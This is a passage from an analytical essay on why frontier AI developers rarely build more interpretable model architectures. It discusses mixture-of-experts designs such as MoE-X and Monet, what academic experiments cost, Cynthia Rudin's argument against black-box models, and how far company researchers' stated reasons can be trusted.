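The researchers also trained MoE-X in two sizes on web text. The smaller version predicted one collection of text slightly worse than an ordinary mixture of experts of that size, and the larger version slightly better. ReLU experts may therefore be the sort of change that, according to the organisational explanation, companies will ignore even though it hardly harms performance. But the larger model used only 555 million parameters per token, and a small difference at that size might grow in a frontier model.

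Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), from Korea University, KAIST and AIGEN Sciences, took the idea of many experts much further in *Monet*. Ordinary mixtures of experts have too few experts for each to specialise in one subject, so the researchers gave each layer 262,144. Storing that many separately would take a lot of memory. They calculated that a million experts, even of the smallest possible size, would need 4.3 billion parameters in each layer of a medium-sized model. Monet instead builds each expert from two halves, so it can make 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts while storing only 512 first halves and 512 second halves.

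Park and colleagues added two terms to the training objective. One rewards the model for assigning each token to an expert with high confidence, and the other spreads the work across experts. They trained models with 850 million to 4.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. At the largest size, the better of their two versions averaged 51.1% on eight benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for a slightly smaller ordinary model trained in the same way. The gap was 1.7 points when the models saw five worked examples before each question. Park and colleagues call these results competitive. The scores are close, but the ordinary model had the higher average at every size.

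The experts are less specialized than one might expect from how many there are. One that Park and colleagues label "Chemical Compounds" responds strongly to sulphur dioxide and hypochlorous acid, but also to "Formula F1" and "Formula F2" in text that seems to be about animal feed. It may be detecting something closer to letters followed by numbers. Monet also scored below the ordinary transformer for coverage in the chess test. Yang and colleagues suspect that the experts can't work independently because they share halves. To combine first half 3 with second half 20, and first half 7 with second half 41, the model must also activate 3 with 41 and 7 with 20.

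Other outsiders have studied mixtures of experts that developers had built. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) compares dense models and mixtures of experts in the OLMo family, whose weights anyone can download. In the mixtures of experts, a single neuron was often enough to detect a concept almost perfectly, while the dense models needed several. Models in one family can also differ in their training data and number of neurons, so the routing may not explain the whole difference. But this comparison, together with the chess results and the toy experiments by Chaudhari and colleagues, suggests that companies made their models somewhat easier to interpret when they adopted mixtures of experts to save money.

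### Why outsiders are an imperfect comparison

Outside researchers can afford to test designs only on small models. Based on the published settings, the larger MoE-X model took about 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations to train and the largest Monet model about 2.5 × 10²¹. Meta used roughly 350,000 times as many operations as MoE-X, and 15,000 times as many as Monet, to train Llama 3. At $2 an hour for a chip running at 40% of its top speed, the academic runs would cost about $150 and $3,500. The real costs were probably higher, since small research projects rarely use chips that efficiently and usually need several attempts. A university group can still pay for such experiments, so money doesn't explain why more groups don't run them.

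Cost explains why outside researchers' results have little influence on frontier developers. A design that works at 4 billion parameters still needs a more expensive test in an intermediate-sized model. Doctoral students can download a capable model for free, so studying finished models is cheaper than designing new ones, whatever the students think of design.

Outside researchers also take many of their questions and tools from the companies. Yang and colleagues and Park and colleagues both start from the superposition hypothesis, which Anthropic's researchers did much to develop. For comparison, Park and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its own Gemma 2 models and released for free. If Google DeepMind had instead released models with readable neurons, academics might have written more papers about such models. Researchers who hope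 to work at these companies have another reason to learn the companies' methods.

Outside researchers have also influenced the laboratories. One outside group focused on sparse autoencoders before Anthropic settled on them, so outsiders were not simply copying a method that suited the companies. Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor, has argued for more independence. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), an essay he wrote for a meeting that Anthropic and Goodfire organised, he urged the field to "diversify away from AI safety". He also recommended deeper theory, analysis of problems people care about, and more concrete improvements to models. He did not recommend building models that are easier to interpret, although he has no frontier employer who might object.

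### The case for replacing black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for interpretable design in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argued that a separate explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also disputed the belief that interpretable models have to be less accurate.

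One of Rudin's examples was predicting whether someone will be arrested again. American courts had used COMPAS, a proprietary system that may draw on more than a hundred pieces of information. A list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate. Rudin thought companies had little reason to look for such rules, since they can charge for a secret model but not for three lines that anyone can copy. Her explanation is organisational, but it concerns a company's profits more than its researchers' authority.

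The usual reply to Rudin is that most of her evidence comes from structured data, such as a table with columns for age and number of offences. Each column already means something to a person, so a short rule can combine them. A language model receives tokens whose meaning depends on the surrounding text, and no short list of rules can write a computer program or answer a medical question. Rudin also discussed interpretable image classifiers that identify bird species, but that task is much narrower than predicting any possible text. She limited her claim about accuracy mainly to data with meaningful features.

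Her point about unfaithful explanations applies more directly to language models. The GPT-4 autoencoder lost a great deal of what the model needed for its predictions, so an explanation in terms of the autoencoder's features would be incomplete. Mechanistic interpretability researchers can partly answer her point by intervening on the model's own components and observing the effect. But as *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* points out, it is hard to combine many small interventions into an account of the model's overall behaviour.

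Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally good interpretable model exists. This would not affect frontier models, because no interpretable design performs as well. Her weaker proposal would require organisations introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. This would be more useful here, because it would give companies a reason to measure *k* and let outsiders see whether a rejected design would have cost twice as much or a hundred times as much.

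Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who later contributed to the review by Sharkey and colleagues, made a similar criticism of the AI safety community. In his *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), he asked why its interpretability researchers did so little work on building models that are easier to study. He found this odd because changing a model before or during training combines well with analysing it afterwards. OpenAI's researchers later did both in their work on weight-sparse transformers.

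Casper criticized researchers outside the companies as well as inside them. If nonprofits and academics were neglecting design too, a lack of authority over commercial models cannot be the whole explanation. Habit, the cost of training and the availability of free models probably contributed.

### What company researchers say about design

Chris Olah once hoped that interpretability would change how people build models. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) described a future in which a better understanding of models moved machine learning towards deliberate design. Developers would know why a model worked instead of trying many changes and keeping whichever scored best. Hubinger warns at the start that the post is his interpretation of Olah's beliefs, although the two had discussed it at length. Olah, then at OpenAI, thanked him for it in the comments.

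This plan does not require interpretability researchers to have any authority. Suppose some ways of building advanced AI produce systems that are easier to make safe. If interpretability research makes one of these ways the fastest, companies that care only about speed will choose it. But ordinary training and automated searches for better architectures are hard to beat.

Potts gives two examples of interpretability research affecting architecture. The first is the discovery that transformers contain induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. Potts says this discovery led to better state space models, a family of designs that process long texts with relatively little computation. He also credits careful study of transformers with improving how they represent the position of each word, which helped make today's long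 contexts possible.

In these cases, understanding one model helped people build a more capable one, which any training team would want. The new models were not necessarily easier to understand. Potts also counts informal analysis as interpretability "in a broad sense", and by that definition almost any careful engineer influences architecture by doing interpretability research. His examples are therefore weak evidence that an interpretability team could get a company to adopt a design for the sake of transparency.

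Olah's later statements and work put more emphasis on existing models. 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* lists among its topics why he thinks it is necessary to work with the largest models. By then he was at Anthropic, where he later helped run the SoLU project and where his team later rejected a purely architectural solution to polysemantic neurons.

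Leo Gao at OpenAI and the team Neel Nanda leads at Google DeepMind also prefer methods that work on finished models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move from complete reverse engineering to narrower problems on which it can measure progress.

In these statements, no researcher says directly whether a company would adopt a more interpretable architecture if its researchers asked. The closest is a 2022 prediction by Anthropic's researchers that it would be hard to persuade people to adopt a less efficient design. No interpretability researcher at a frontier company appears to have said publicly that the company turned down a specific design.

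### How far to trust the stated reasons

The experiments at Anthropic and OpenAI make those researchers' reasons more credible than similar statements from people who never trained an alternative architecture. Interpretability researchers who cannot choose the architecture may sincerely come to believe that it doesn't matter much, because people tend to find reasons for doing what they already have to do. But Olah's team changed its mind only after running its own experiments, and there is no sign that anyone had refused it a design before then.

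Employees may also leave out some reasons. An interpretability researcher can say publicly that a design performs badly without causing trouble at work, but saying that colleagues refused to test it would criticise the company and might reveal how it trains its models. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce them. Jan Leike complained publicly about the company's priorities as he resigned. Technical reasons will therefore be overrepresented in what current employees say, and the absence of complaints about rejected designs is weak evidence that employees had none.

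People who promote interpretable designs have their own incentives. Academics need to publish positive results, and Guide Labs sells an interpretable model. Their claims that interpretability requires little sacrifice deserve as much caution as a frontier researcher's claim that it requires too much.

Statements that go against a speaker's interest are more useful. Anthropic and Google DeepMind employees helped write the 2025 review, and presenting reverse engineering as clearly the best approach would have suited them, since it is most of what their teams do. The review instead questions that approach, though it cautions that it does not necessarily represent each author's view. It also reports that many interpretable designs have performed poorly, and most of its authors had no frontier employer whose interests might have influenced them.
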